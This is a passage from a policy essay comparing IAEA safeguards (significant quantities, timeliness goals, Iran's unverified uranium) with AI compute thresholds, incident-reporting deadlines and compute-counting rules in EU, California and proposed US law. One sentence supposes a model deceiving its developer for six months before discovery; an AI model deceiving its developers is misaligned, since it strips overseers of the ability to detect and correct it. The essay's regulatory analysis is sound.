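| 8 kg | 8 | 50 | 90% |
| 4 kg | 4 | 88 | 68% |
| 1 kg | 1 | 180 | 25% |

Halving the SQ to 4 kg increases the number of checks per visit at this store from 50 to 88. If inspectors also had to visit twice as often, as Moore estimates, they would make about three and a half times as many measurements a year. Cutting the SQ to 1 kg, as Cochran and Paine wanted, means measuring nine out of every ten containers.

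The last column supports another part of Pellaud's reply, that the chance of detection is a "continuum" and not a step. In this store, a state that took 4 kg under the existing rules would face a 68% chance of discovery. Many governments would be afraid to take that risk, though one that badly wanted a bomb might take it.

The formula also shows that the SQ is only one of the settings inspectors can change. With 88 checks, they have a 90% chance of detecting a diversion if four containers have been emptied and a 99% chance if eight have. The IAEA could describe the same work as a goal of 90% for 4 kg or 99% for 8 kg. A member state that wants tougher inspections could therefore ask for a higher detection probability rather than a lower SQ, which might be easier politically.

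The two descriptions are not always equivalent, however. Inspectors also use the SQ to judge whether a discrepancy in a plant's books is large enough to worry about, and to decide how often to visit small stores whose contents a state could combine. Raising the detection probability for 8 kg doesn't settle either question. At large plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid, measurement errors alone can exceed a low SQ, so more sampling would not be enough.

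Kyd put the IAEA's spending on inspections at $68 million a year, for about 200 inspectors and 1,000 facilities, and said this spending could easily double if inspectors had to account for losses at the lower levels. He added that the Agency's 121 member states preferred the higher values partly for this reason. Moore made the same point in 2025, describing the IAEA as chronically underfunded and any change to the SQ as politically charged.

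Industry would also have had to pay. Marilyn Meigs, of an American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, said that companies would have to refit their plants to measure smaller quantities, which would be so expensive that nobody would do it. She suspected that the real aim was to shut down reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. Cochran did dislike reprocessing, and said the world would be better off without weapons-usable material in commerce, but whether 8 kg is too much doesn't depend on his motive.

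Meigs also pointed out that nobody had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because inspectors who aim to find losses of 8 kg may well have missed a loss of 2 kg. The argument would be much stronger if inspectors had looked hard for small losses and found none.

The budget argument is a reasonable case for limiting inspection, but a poor one for keeping 8 kg in a definition of when a bomb becomes possible. The IAEA could publish one figure for the amount that might be enough for a bomb and another for the amount its inspectors can afford to look for. It now uses a single number for both, and people outside the Agency naturally assume that number describes what a bomb requires. Moore writes that if a state can divert enough for a weapon without crossing the current levels, there is an arguable "hole" in the system, which somebody should keep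 under review.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The lawmakers behind the EU's AI Act looked for a number that would separate the leading models from the rest. When negotiators agreed the Act in December 2023, the European Commission explained that 10^25 operations captured the most advanced general-purpose models of the time, namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. This fits the Act's standard for systemic risk, which is also relative. Nobody derived the AI thresholds, including this one, from an estimate of how much computation a dangerous model needs.

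When President Biden issued his executive order in October 2023, no publicly known model had reached its general threshold of 10^26 operations. The reporting duty therefore applied to no existing models and was meant for the next generation. The threshold was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce worked out better technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later that year California's legislature adopted the threshold as a definition in state law, along with the order's wording about "integer or floating-point operations".

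A factor of ten makes a large difference to who has to comply. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out in March 2024 what it would cost to reach each threshold. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which now wants the lower one in federal law.) He started with Nvidia's H100, then the company's latest chip for AI, and made these assumptions:

- the chip can do 2 × 10^15 operations a second in a fast, low-precision number format;
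- a well-run training job uses 40% of that, or 8 × 10^14 operations a second, which comes to 2.88 × 10^18 an hour;
- a large customer pays $2 for each hour of a chip's time.

A developer would need about 34.7 million chip-hours, costing $69.4 million, to reach 10^26 operations. Clark multiplied that cost by 1.5 to allow for bugs, hardware failures and general mistakes, which gave about $104 million. The same calculation for 10^25 operations gives $10.4 million.

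These estimates cover chip rental for one training run. They leave out salaries, data and the earlier experiments a developer needs to work out how to set up the run, so becoming a company that can train such a model cost a good deal more. Different hardware gives a similar order of magnitude: for Nvidia's older A100 chips, Clark estimated $119 million for 10^26, before any allowance for mistakes.

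Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected. Both thresholds are round numbers, and moving one step up or down changes the cost by a factor of ten. An error of that size in the 8 kg SQ would make it 80 kg or 800 grams.

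Another weakness of the method is that a threshold set around one year's leading models identifies who was ahead that year, whether or not they were dangerous. GPT-4 had been on the market for months when the negotiators chose 10^25, and it had caused no catastrophe. The lawmakers were acting out of caution about what might come next. That can be sensible, but it means that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 rests on a physical argument of the kind that Cochran and Paine could attack, or the IAEA could defend, with calculations.

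### The dispute over a federal threshold

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) is a set of proposals written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover only developers that make models taking more than 10^25 operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

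Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) gave only financial thresholds as examples: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. By 2026 the company had raised the revenue figure fivefold, limited it to revenue from AI and added a compute test.

The financial test is the main reason small companies are exempt. At Clark's 2024 prices, a startup could have crossed the compute threshold of 10^25 with little more than $10 million of chip time, but it would have stayed outside the rules until its revenue or research budget became very large. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese commentary on the proposal, 陈 (2026) counted only five companies that met both tests: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The compute test has a narrower effect, exempting rich companies that use or sell AI but don't train large models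 of their own.

Covered developers would have to test their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and publish a summary of the results. They would also have to issue a risk report at least every six months, certify each year that they had followed their own safety framework, hire an independent evaluator and maintain a security programme that could withstand spies and disloyal staff. It's therefore reasonable for a company to care which side of the threshold it falls on.

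The argument became public in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put the framework's ideas into legislative language and did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law.

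David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, attacked the bill's threshold on October 17 in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" The post appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies, but warned that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

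Safety advocates objected less to who the draft covered than to how hard it made it to stop a model. According to 陈, the Commerce Department could seek a halt only if a risk was foreseeable and imminent, came from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and threatened either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Even then, the department would have to persuade a federal judge. 陈 noted that no publicly disclosed AI incident had reached that level. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic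 soon said it would revise the text.

A bill can be broad at one threshold and narrow at another. Anthropic's draft used a fairly low compute threshold to decide which models deserve attention, and a very high harm threshold to decide when the government may intervene. Sacks objected to the low compute threshold and the safety advocates to the high harm threshold, so both complaints could be right.

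The dispute resumed on November 30, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for federal legislation with risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside the companies and limits on the speed of development. The heavier the duties, the more it matters who has to carry them. Sacks replied the same day, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He said that the 10^25 threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations behind the leading models, so the rules would reach developers of much less capable systems. Large laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than smaller firms and independent developers, which would help established companies against their challengers.

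Anthropic's best argument for the lower number is that a threshold of 10^26 already misses important models, since the company says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less compute. The framework adds that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall further. It recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that lawmakers may later want a threshold based on capabilities.

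Anthropic relies on the financial test to protect small companies. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with US state and local governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting such a threshold. Amodei has also cited California's law and New York's RAISE Act, which use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, as examples of how to protect smaller laboratories. Lawfare reports that startups contest this.

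Sacks's comparison with 10^27 is less decisive than it looks because it considers only the very largest models. If several of the most capable models of 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, they are within a factor of ten of 10^25. It would be strange not to call them frontier models just because a bigger one exists. However, Anthropic's disclosure doesn't show that danger begins anywhere near 10^25. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 might cover most of the same models and fewer harmless ones, and a preference for round powers of ten is a weak reason to rule it out.

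The word "eventually" in Sacks's post matters more than the factor of a hundred. As computation gets cheaper, more companies each year will be able to afford 10^25 operations. The revenue threshold rises only with inflation, while AI companies can grow far faster than that. A startup with $100 million in AI revenue that doubles every year would pass $500 million in its third year, and its lawyers and investors would account for the cost of compliance long before then. A financial test therefore protects small companies, but gives less protection to one that is about to become a serious competitor.

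Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Sacks is right that the burden is a hundred times heavier for the smaller company relative to its size, but Anthropic can fairly answer that 1% is unlikely to ruin a company. The same bill would ruin a startup with revenue of $10 million, so much of Sacks's objection depends on whether Congress keeps both of Anthropic's tests or only the compute test.

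A simple inequality helps to locate the deeper disagreement. Extra scrutiny of a model is worth its cost when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the model would otherwise cause a catastrophe, *r* is the share of that risk which scrutiny removes, *L* is the damage and *C* is the cost of complying. Take $5 million for the cost, and suppose that scrutiny removes a tenth of the risk. If the catastrophe would do $1 billion in damage, the point at which California's definition begins, the rules pay for themselves only when *p* is above 5%. If it would do $100 billion in damage, they pay at anything above 0.05%.

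People who expect AI disasters to be rare and moderate will therefore want a high threshold, and people who fear enormous ones will want a low threshold, even if they agree about every model's capabilities. Sacks could add that *C* should include the companies never founded and the products never built because of the rules. Nobody has good figures for those losses, or for *p* in models trained with 10^25 operations. The IAEA's critics and defenders, by contrast, shared an estimate of what the inspections cost.

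Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would prefer to avoid an approval regime altogether and rely on product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes. With liability, legislators don't have to guess in advance how much computation is dangerous. But courts act only after the harm is done, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a model did $100 billion in damage, the smaller developers that a high compute threshold leaves out would be the least able to pay. Governments can use both approaches. Strict European liability rules are due to take effect on December 9, 2026, and will apply alongside the AI Act and its 10^25 threshold.

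The two sides agree more about whom to regulate than about where to set the threshold. Sacks accepts that some rules could be reasonable for true frontier companies, and a bill with both of Anthropic's tests would for now cover roughly the five companies 陈 named. But Sacks distrusts how such a bill might change later. Anthropic's offer of a yearly review would reassure him only if the agency in charge could raise the threshold as easily as lower it.

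## Setting the time limits

The IAEA's detection goal includes a time limit as well as a significant quantity. The model safeguards agreement calls for "timely" detection, so the Agency had to decide how long a diversion could go unnoticed. The advisory group that recommended the SQ values also proposed the time limits. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the group submitted its estimates in 1977 and described them as provisional guidelines for planning and judging inspections, not as requirements.

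### From conversion time to inspection dates

The limits start from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA assumes that all the workshops already exist and that the engineers have practised on substitute materials and have built and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. The estimate leaves out the time needed to carry the material to the workshop and assemble the weapon.

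Conversion time depends mostly on the form of the material. Engineers can cast and machine plutonium metal straight away, but they have to turn oxide powder into metal first. Used reactor fuel takes longer because they must dissolve it and extract the plutonium, and the fuel is so radioactive that they have to work behind heavy shielding. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment.

The 2001 edition of the glossary, which Cochran reproduces, gave three timeliness goals: one month for fresh direct-use material, three months for the same material in used fuel, and one year for material that needs enrichment or time in a reactor. The last column below shows how long the bomb parts could have been ready when the goal runs out, counting a month as 30 days.

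| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Parts ready before the goal runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 20–23 days earlier |
| The same, as fresh compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 9–23 days earlier |
| The same, in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | Up to 2 months earlier |
| Uranium enriched below 20%, natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year | Up to 9 months earlier |

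The goals determine how often inspectors visit. A store of fresh plutonium needs a check about once a month, and a store of natural uranium about once a year. These visits are meant to catch an "abrupt" diversion, in which a state takes a whole SQ at once. To catch a state that takes a little at a time, inspectors depend on the plant's periodic material accounting.

The IAEA applies different goals in different states. After it discovered secret programmes in the early 1990s, it drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. If the Agency concludes that a state with a protocol has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it can take longer to detect a diversion, on the reasoning that a state without hidden workshops would have to build some first. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) date this approach, known as integrated safeguards, to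 around 2000, and the move to a separate plan for each state to 2004.

The 2022 glossary keeps the table of conversion times but no longer lists the three goals in the chapter that used to include them. The IAEA now sets a performance target for each state, such as a required chance of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a certain period. Detection time, defined in 2001 as the *maximum* time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, is now an estimate of the time *available* for detection. But the old figures are still in use, and the IAEA quoted the one-month goal to Iran in 2025.

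### Whether detection leaves time to act

Detection is useful for stopping a bomb only if somebody can still act on it. If *d* is the delay before inspectors notice a diversion, *r* is the time governments need to respond and *c* is the conversion time, then the warning comes early enough when

*d* + *r* < *c*.

For every material in the table, the goal is at least as long as the highest estimate of conversion time. If a state takes the material just after an inspection and the inspectors discover the loss just as the goal period ends, *d* alone takes up all the available time.

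Cochran made this criticism at a 2005 conference that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, held with King's College London. He did not dispute the estimate of 7–10 days for metal. By his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in July 1945. He was puzzled that the IAEA would accept a goal of a month when its own estimate was so much shorter.

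He also thought a month was too short, because diplomats could not put enough pressure on a government in that time, and Agency staff could not even write their report and get it through the Board to the Security Council. This complaint is consistent with the previous one because *d* and *r* are separate quantities. Weekly inspections would require more than four times as many visits a year and would reduce *d*, but they would not reduce *r*.

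Cochran also thought some of the longer conversion times were too generous. A state with its own reprocessing plant could take plutonium that the plant had already separated, so he would count weeks instead of months. For low-enriched uranium, he looked at separative work, a standard measure of enrichment effort. Producing 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU). A state that starts with ordinary power-station fuel and is willing to waste some of it needs only about 900 SWU.

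The IAEA's assumptions are a partial answer. The conversion times assume that a state has a tested bomb waiting for its core, which few governments do, and a reprocessing plant, without which it would need far longer than the table allows. Cochran himself cites an Oak Ridge study that estimated a crude plant would take four to six months to build and would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week after starting up. The conversion times are therefore closer to minimums than forecasts. This answer applies mainly to states with little nuclear industry.

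The IAEA also supplements visits on fixed dates with seals and cameras, and in some states it can receive data remotely or arrive at short notice. Suppose inspectors visit a store of plutonium metal once a month on average, but on unpredictable days, and always notice a missing SQ. The chance that at least one visit falls within the ten days after a diversion is 1 − e^(−10/30), or about 28%. With a conversion time of three weeks, it is about 50%. If the monthly visits were on known dates, a state that acted the day after one would face no visit in either period. Unpredictable timing therefore improves the chance of detection without adding visits, though 28% is still a weak deterrent.

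The other answer is that the prospect of detection deters governments. A government that expects the world to find out within a month may decide not to try, even if it could finish one bomb first, because one bomb is a poor defence against the sanctions or air strikes that might follow. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, pointed out that deterrence doesn't work against terrorists, who are immune to political pressure and may be able to hide for a long time.

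Lyman's paper, from the same conference, also has evidence of how slowly people notice and respond to discrepancies in practice. At the British reprocessing plant Thorp, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or roughly 24 SQs. Nobody noticed the growing loss for eight months, although Euratom, the European safeguards authority, was supposed to detect the loss of one SQ within a month. Nobody had stolen the plutonium, but the accounts should still have shown that it was missing. At a Japanese fuel plant, a discrepancy of about 69 kg became public in 1994, and the operator took more than two years to bring it below 10 kg.

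Cochran concluded that timely warning was impossible for the most dangerous materials. He wanted to ban states without nuclear weapons from holding as much as one SQ of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and from running enrichment or reprocessing plants. This would have replaced a detection goal with a ceiling. It was a lot to ask of countries such as Japan and Germany, which had such plants and which the NPT promises access to peaceful nuclear technology. A less drastic option is to let a state keep some of its plants but restrict them to lengthen *c*.

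### Iran's one-year breakout time

Under the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, Iran could keep up to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, enriched to no more than 3.67%. It could enrich with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, all at Natanz, where inspectors could ask for daily access. The Obama administration estimated that these limits would lengthen Iran's "breakout time" from two or three months to at least a year for the deal's first ten years.

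Breakout time is the time a state would need, once it decided to break the rules, to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. It does not include turning the uranium into metal parts, which would take some weeks more. To estimate breakout time, analysts divide the remaining separative work by the amount the centrifuges can do in a year. Iran's oldest machines could each do roughly 1 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them would have needed nearly 13 months to do the 5,400 SWU in Cochran's calculation. Iran could have saved some time by starting with its permitted stock, and government analysts used more detailed models, but this crude estimate is close to the official figure.

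Unlike the IAEA's goals, the one-year breakout time was chosen to leave governments time to respond. If inspectors noticed a breakout within a month, governments would have had about eleven months to argue, impose sanctions or prepare an attack, though nobody could prove that was enough.

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the breakout time had fallen to about 12 days. Iran had installed better centrifuges and, since 2021, had been enriching uranium to 60%. In November 2024 it announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of this material, in retaliation for a resolution by the IAEA's Board, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

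Enriching uranium from 60% to the 90% or so that weapon designers prefer takes relatively little work, because most of the work of enrichment goes into removing the unwanted isotope at the beginning, when there is a great deal of it. On the standard formula, producing 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from 60% material takes about 72 SWU if the operators leave 20% uranium-235 in the waste, or about one seventy-fifth of the work from natural uranium. A hidden plant with 200 centrifuges that do 5 SWU a year each, the figure Cochran uses for a second-generation Pakistani design, would need more than five years to make enough for a bomb from natural uranium, but about 26 days from 60% material. Cochran thought that a state could readily hide a plant of this size.

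Even without this last step, the IAEA classifies Iran's 60% enriched uranium gas as direct-use material, with a conversion time of one to three weeks.

### Seventeen months without verification

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. At 60%, that is about ten and a half SQs.

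In a letter dated July 30, 47 days after the bombing started, the IAEA reminded Iran that the Agency's timeliness goal for one SQ of highly enriched uranium was one month, so verification was overdue. According to a footnote to the report, such goals are "performance targets" for the Agency's own work, and the longer inspectors stay away, the greater the risk that they cannot give any assurance.

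They have stayed away from this material ever since. The latest IAEA report went to member states on November 13, 2026, and the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reported that the Agency still could not verify the stock. By then 17 months had passed, which is 17 times the timeliness goal and about 25 times the longest conversion time for uranium in this form. The low-enriched uranium at the bombed sites passed its own one-year limit in June 2026.

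Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites in the second half of 2025. After the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, the IAEA stopped work again, and it has since inspected only the Bushehr power plant. Its visits there in early June and mid-September roughly matched the three-month interval set in the goals for used fuel. The IAEA is therefore keeping to its timetable at a reactor that runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, but it has no access to the material that could be made into a bomb in weeks.

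Iran says the attacks are the reason. In February 2026 it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). In November it said that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under American threats of further attacks, but that it was committed to resuming its obligations when conditions allowed. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but insists that Iran cannot suspend the agreement.

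An overdue inspection does not show that Iran has diverted any uranium. The material may be under rubble or in the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of it. Satellite images from before the February attacks showed regular traffic around the tunnel entrance, which might have been for removal, repairs or guard duty. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran told the IAEA when the strikes began in 2025 that it had taken "special measures" to protect its material, and promised to explain them in due time. The IAEA can say only that it doesn't know what happened to the material and has lost "continuity of knowledge". A single visit would not restore that continuity, because inspectors first need a new account of the stock from Iran to check.

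Iran also announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, but nobody from the IAEA has ever seen it. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the Agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the bombed tunnels, and it may well be in ruins. But if it works, it could hold far more than the 200 centrifuges in the example above.

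Missing the one-month goal had no automatic consequence. Under the IAEA's Statute, a finding of non-compliance should lead to a report to the Security Council. In September 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany introduced a resolution to report Iran. They said in a joint statement, published in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the Board had postponed the report "for more than a year" to give Iran more chances. Two months later they were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

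The Iranian case therefore gives two very different values for *r*. Israel attacked one day after the Board's finding, while the Board's procedure took more than a year. No conversion time in the IAEA's table is long enough to allow for a response as slow as the Board's. Israel's attack was fast enough, but it ended the inspections that would have shown whether it had worked.

### Deadlines and waiting periods for AI

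A time limit's starting point matters as well as its length. Nuclear safeguards once required a state to describe a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The IAEA now asks for the design as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the newer rule in 2021, which is one reason the IAEA learned of the Isfahan plant so late.

The AI Act similarly requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model *will* meet it. The preamble justifies the early start by noting that companies reserve their computers well in advance, so they can tell before training ends that a model will exceed 10^25 operations.

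Without that provision, two weeks would be a long time. A company training a model on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach 10^25 operations in about three days. If the two weeks started only then, training could have used nearly 6 × 10^25 operations by the deadline. The preamble doesn't explain why the period is two weeks. It looks like an ordinary administrative deadline, long enough for lawyers to prepare a filing.

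California usually allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for much the same duty. That is a fifth of California's usual limit, so it is unlikely that legislators in both states based their deadlines on how quickly an AI incident gets worse. The voluntary European code of practice for general-purpose models varies the deadline by type of harm, allowing two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The order is sensible, but the code gives no calculation to support the numbers.

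California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, whereas the IAEA's month runs from the diversion. A company that takes six months to notice that its model has deceived it, and then reports within 15 days, has met the deadline. The law has no equivalent of a timeliness goal for the period before discovery, which is when nearly all the delay at Thorp occurred.

Lawmakers would have trouble deriving such a goal even if they wanted one, because nobody has a table of conversion times for AI. For some incidents the conversion time would be close to zero. A thief who steals a model's weights and has enough chips could be running it within hours, so no report could arrive in time to prevent misuse. Reports can still help other companies fix the same vulnerability, and for that purpose 15 days may be tolerable and 72 hours better.

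A waiting period works differently, because the risky step cannot begin until the time is up. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that a developer with a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. If people outside the company found a problem during the wait, they could act before the model had influenced its successor. The wait makes *c* longer, as the limits in the Iran deal did by removing centrifuges, but it imposes the delay directly.

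The "perhaps" and the wide range suggest that the limit is a judgment about how long testing takes rather than a calculation. A more careful version would add up the time evaluators need to examine the model, the time the company needs to fix what they find and the time a government needs to step in. Government action could easily take the longest. If a regulator had to persuade a court before stopping a model, 60 days might be enough to find the danger but not to act on it.

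A fixed wait also slows development proportionally more as development gets faster. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months and can do nothing useful on the next one during the wait. A wait of 90 days would lengthen each cycle by half. If AI researchers cut the cycle to two months, the same wait would make it two and a half times as long. Amodei might welcome that, since he is worried about this kind of acceleration, but it gives companies a strong reason to argue that their latest model is only slightly stronger than the last. The wait would not start until someone had defined "much stronger".

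## Writing the counting rules

A threshold of 10^25 operations means little until somebody decides which operations count toward the total. Arms-control negotiators call such decisions counting rules, and they can matter as much as the number. Under New START, the nuclear treaty the United States and Russia signed in 2010, each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry many more.

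Lawmakers had no settled counting convention to adopt for AI. As *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out, estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier test runs and everything developers do to the model afterwards. California and the EU both wanted a broader count, but their rules differ greatly in how detailed they are.

### What each law counts

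California's one-sentence rule, in the copy of SB 53 on AGORA, includes in the total the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. A company therefore can't stop counting when pre-training ends. But the legislature did not define a material modification, and the statute doesn't mention synthetic data, failed runs, merged models or models that teach other models.

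The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts computation from activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put this into practice with a general rule that companies should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes all computation used to directly update the model's parameters, generate private synthetic data and train any existing weights that the company builds into the model.

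The Commission also lists computation that companies need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public data;
- testing that does not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data;
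- training a parent model whose outputs teach another model, a technique called distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeating intermediate calculations to save memory.

These rules apply to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The Commission also has a lower threshold of 10^23, above which it generally treats a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose. For this threshold it counts only operations that directly update the parameters, so the same model can have two different totals.

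The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter in practice because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The July 2025 text still appears to be current. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm bulletin, gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the rules it describes match the July 2025 text, so the dates look like a mistake rather than evidence of a revision.

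### Where the rules differ or run out

Developers often generate far more synthetic data than they use. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission wants it to count the computation used to generate all 100, because the company needed all of them to find the best ten. In California, a company could argue either that generating data is part of the training run or that it is only preparation, and the statute does not clearly support either reading.

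Failed runs are harder to classify. The Commission does not mention abandoned pre-training runs, but one whose weights nobody reuses seems to fit the exclusion for work that only teaches people something. If the company restarts from a saved copy of those weights, the operations that produced them should count, since they contributed to the model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count discarded work too. They worry that a developer could otherwise hide much of a project by labelling it as something other than training.

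Casper and colleagues worry mainly about distillation, in which one model helps to train another. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to train it. They say the Commission's draft guidelines would have counted the training of such teacher models. The final version excludes it but still counts the computation a teacher uses to generate private training data.

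Excluding the teacher's training compute from a student's total is defensible. If a teacher took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and each student inherited them all, every student would exceed the European threshold, however small it was. But the exclusion also lets a student acquire much of a high-compute teacher's knowledge while its own total stays small.

Casper and colleagues would also exempt training that only reduces risk, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that companies have no reason to skimp on it. Neither law includes this exemption. The Commission counts every update to the parameters, and California counts fine-tuning whatever its purpose. An exemption would require someone to judge whether the safety training had also made the model more capable, and companies and regulators could disagree about that.

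When developers merge several models by combining their weights, the Commission adds up the training operations of all the originals. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each would give a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But if both came from the same base model, which took 5 × 10^24 operations, and each then received another 1 × 10^24, counting the base once gives a total of only 7 × 10^24. Counting it once seems right, because the base model was trained only once, but the Commission has not addressed the case. California's clause refers to "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, and has no rule for merging.

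Developers can also train with less precise arithmetic, which is faster. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. In one of its examples, it uses a speed of 989 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip, which is the chip's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The chip does about twice as many in the 8-bit format that Clark assumed for his cost estimates. A company that switched to 8-bit arithmetic could therefore reach 10^25 operations in about half the time with the same chips.

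California's threshold covers "integer or floating-point operations", so a company that used integer operations in training would have to count them too. The European threshold mentions only floating-point operations.

Neither law counts computation at the time of use. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability which normally takes 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model makes up the difference with repeated attempts or longer reasoning. One practical reason to leave this computation out is that a company can't know before training how much its customers will use the model. But the line between training and use is blurred. During reinforcement learning, a model answers practice questions in much the same way as it answers users, and the computation for those practice answers seems to count under both laws. If a company trains its next model on private records of answers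 to its users, a literal reading of the Commission's rule on synthetic data would also count the computation used to generate those answers.

### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies start from a model that another company trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of that, it uses a one-third test:

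*M* > *O* / 3,

where *M* is the computation used for the modification and *O* is the training compute of the original model. Technology's Legal Edge describes this as a general presumption within a case-by-case assessment.

The test is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The modifier normally keeps the number of parameters the same, so it cancels out, and *M*/*O* is the number of new training tokens divided by the number of original ones. A modification therefore meets the one-third test roughly when the modifier uses more than a third as much data as the original developer did. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet it in 2025 and said it was looking ahead.

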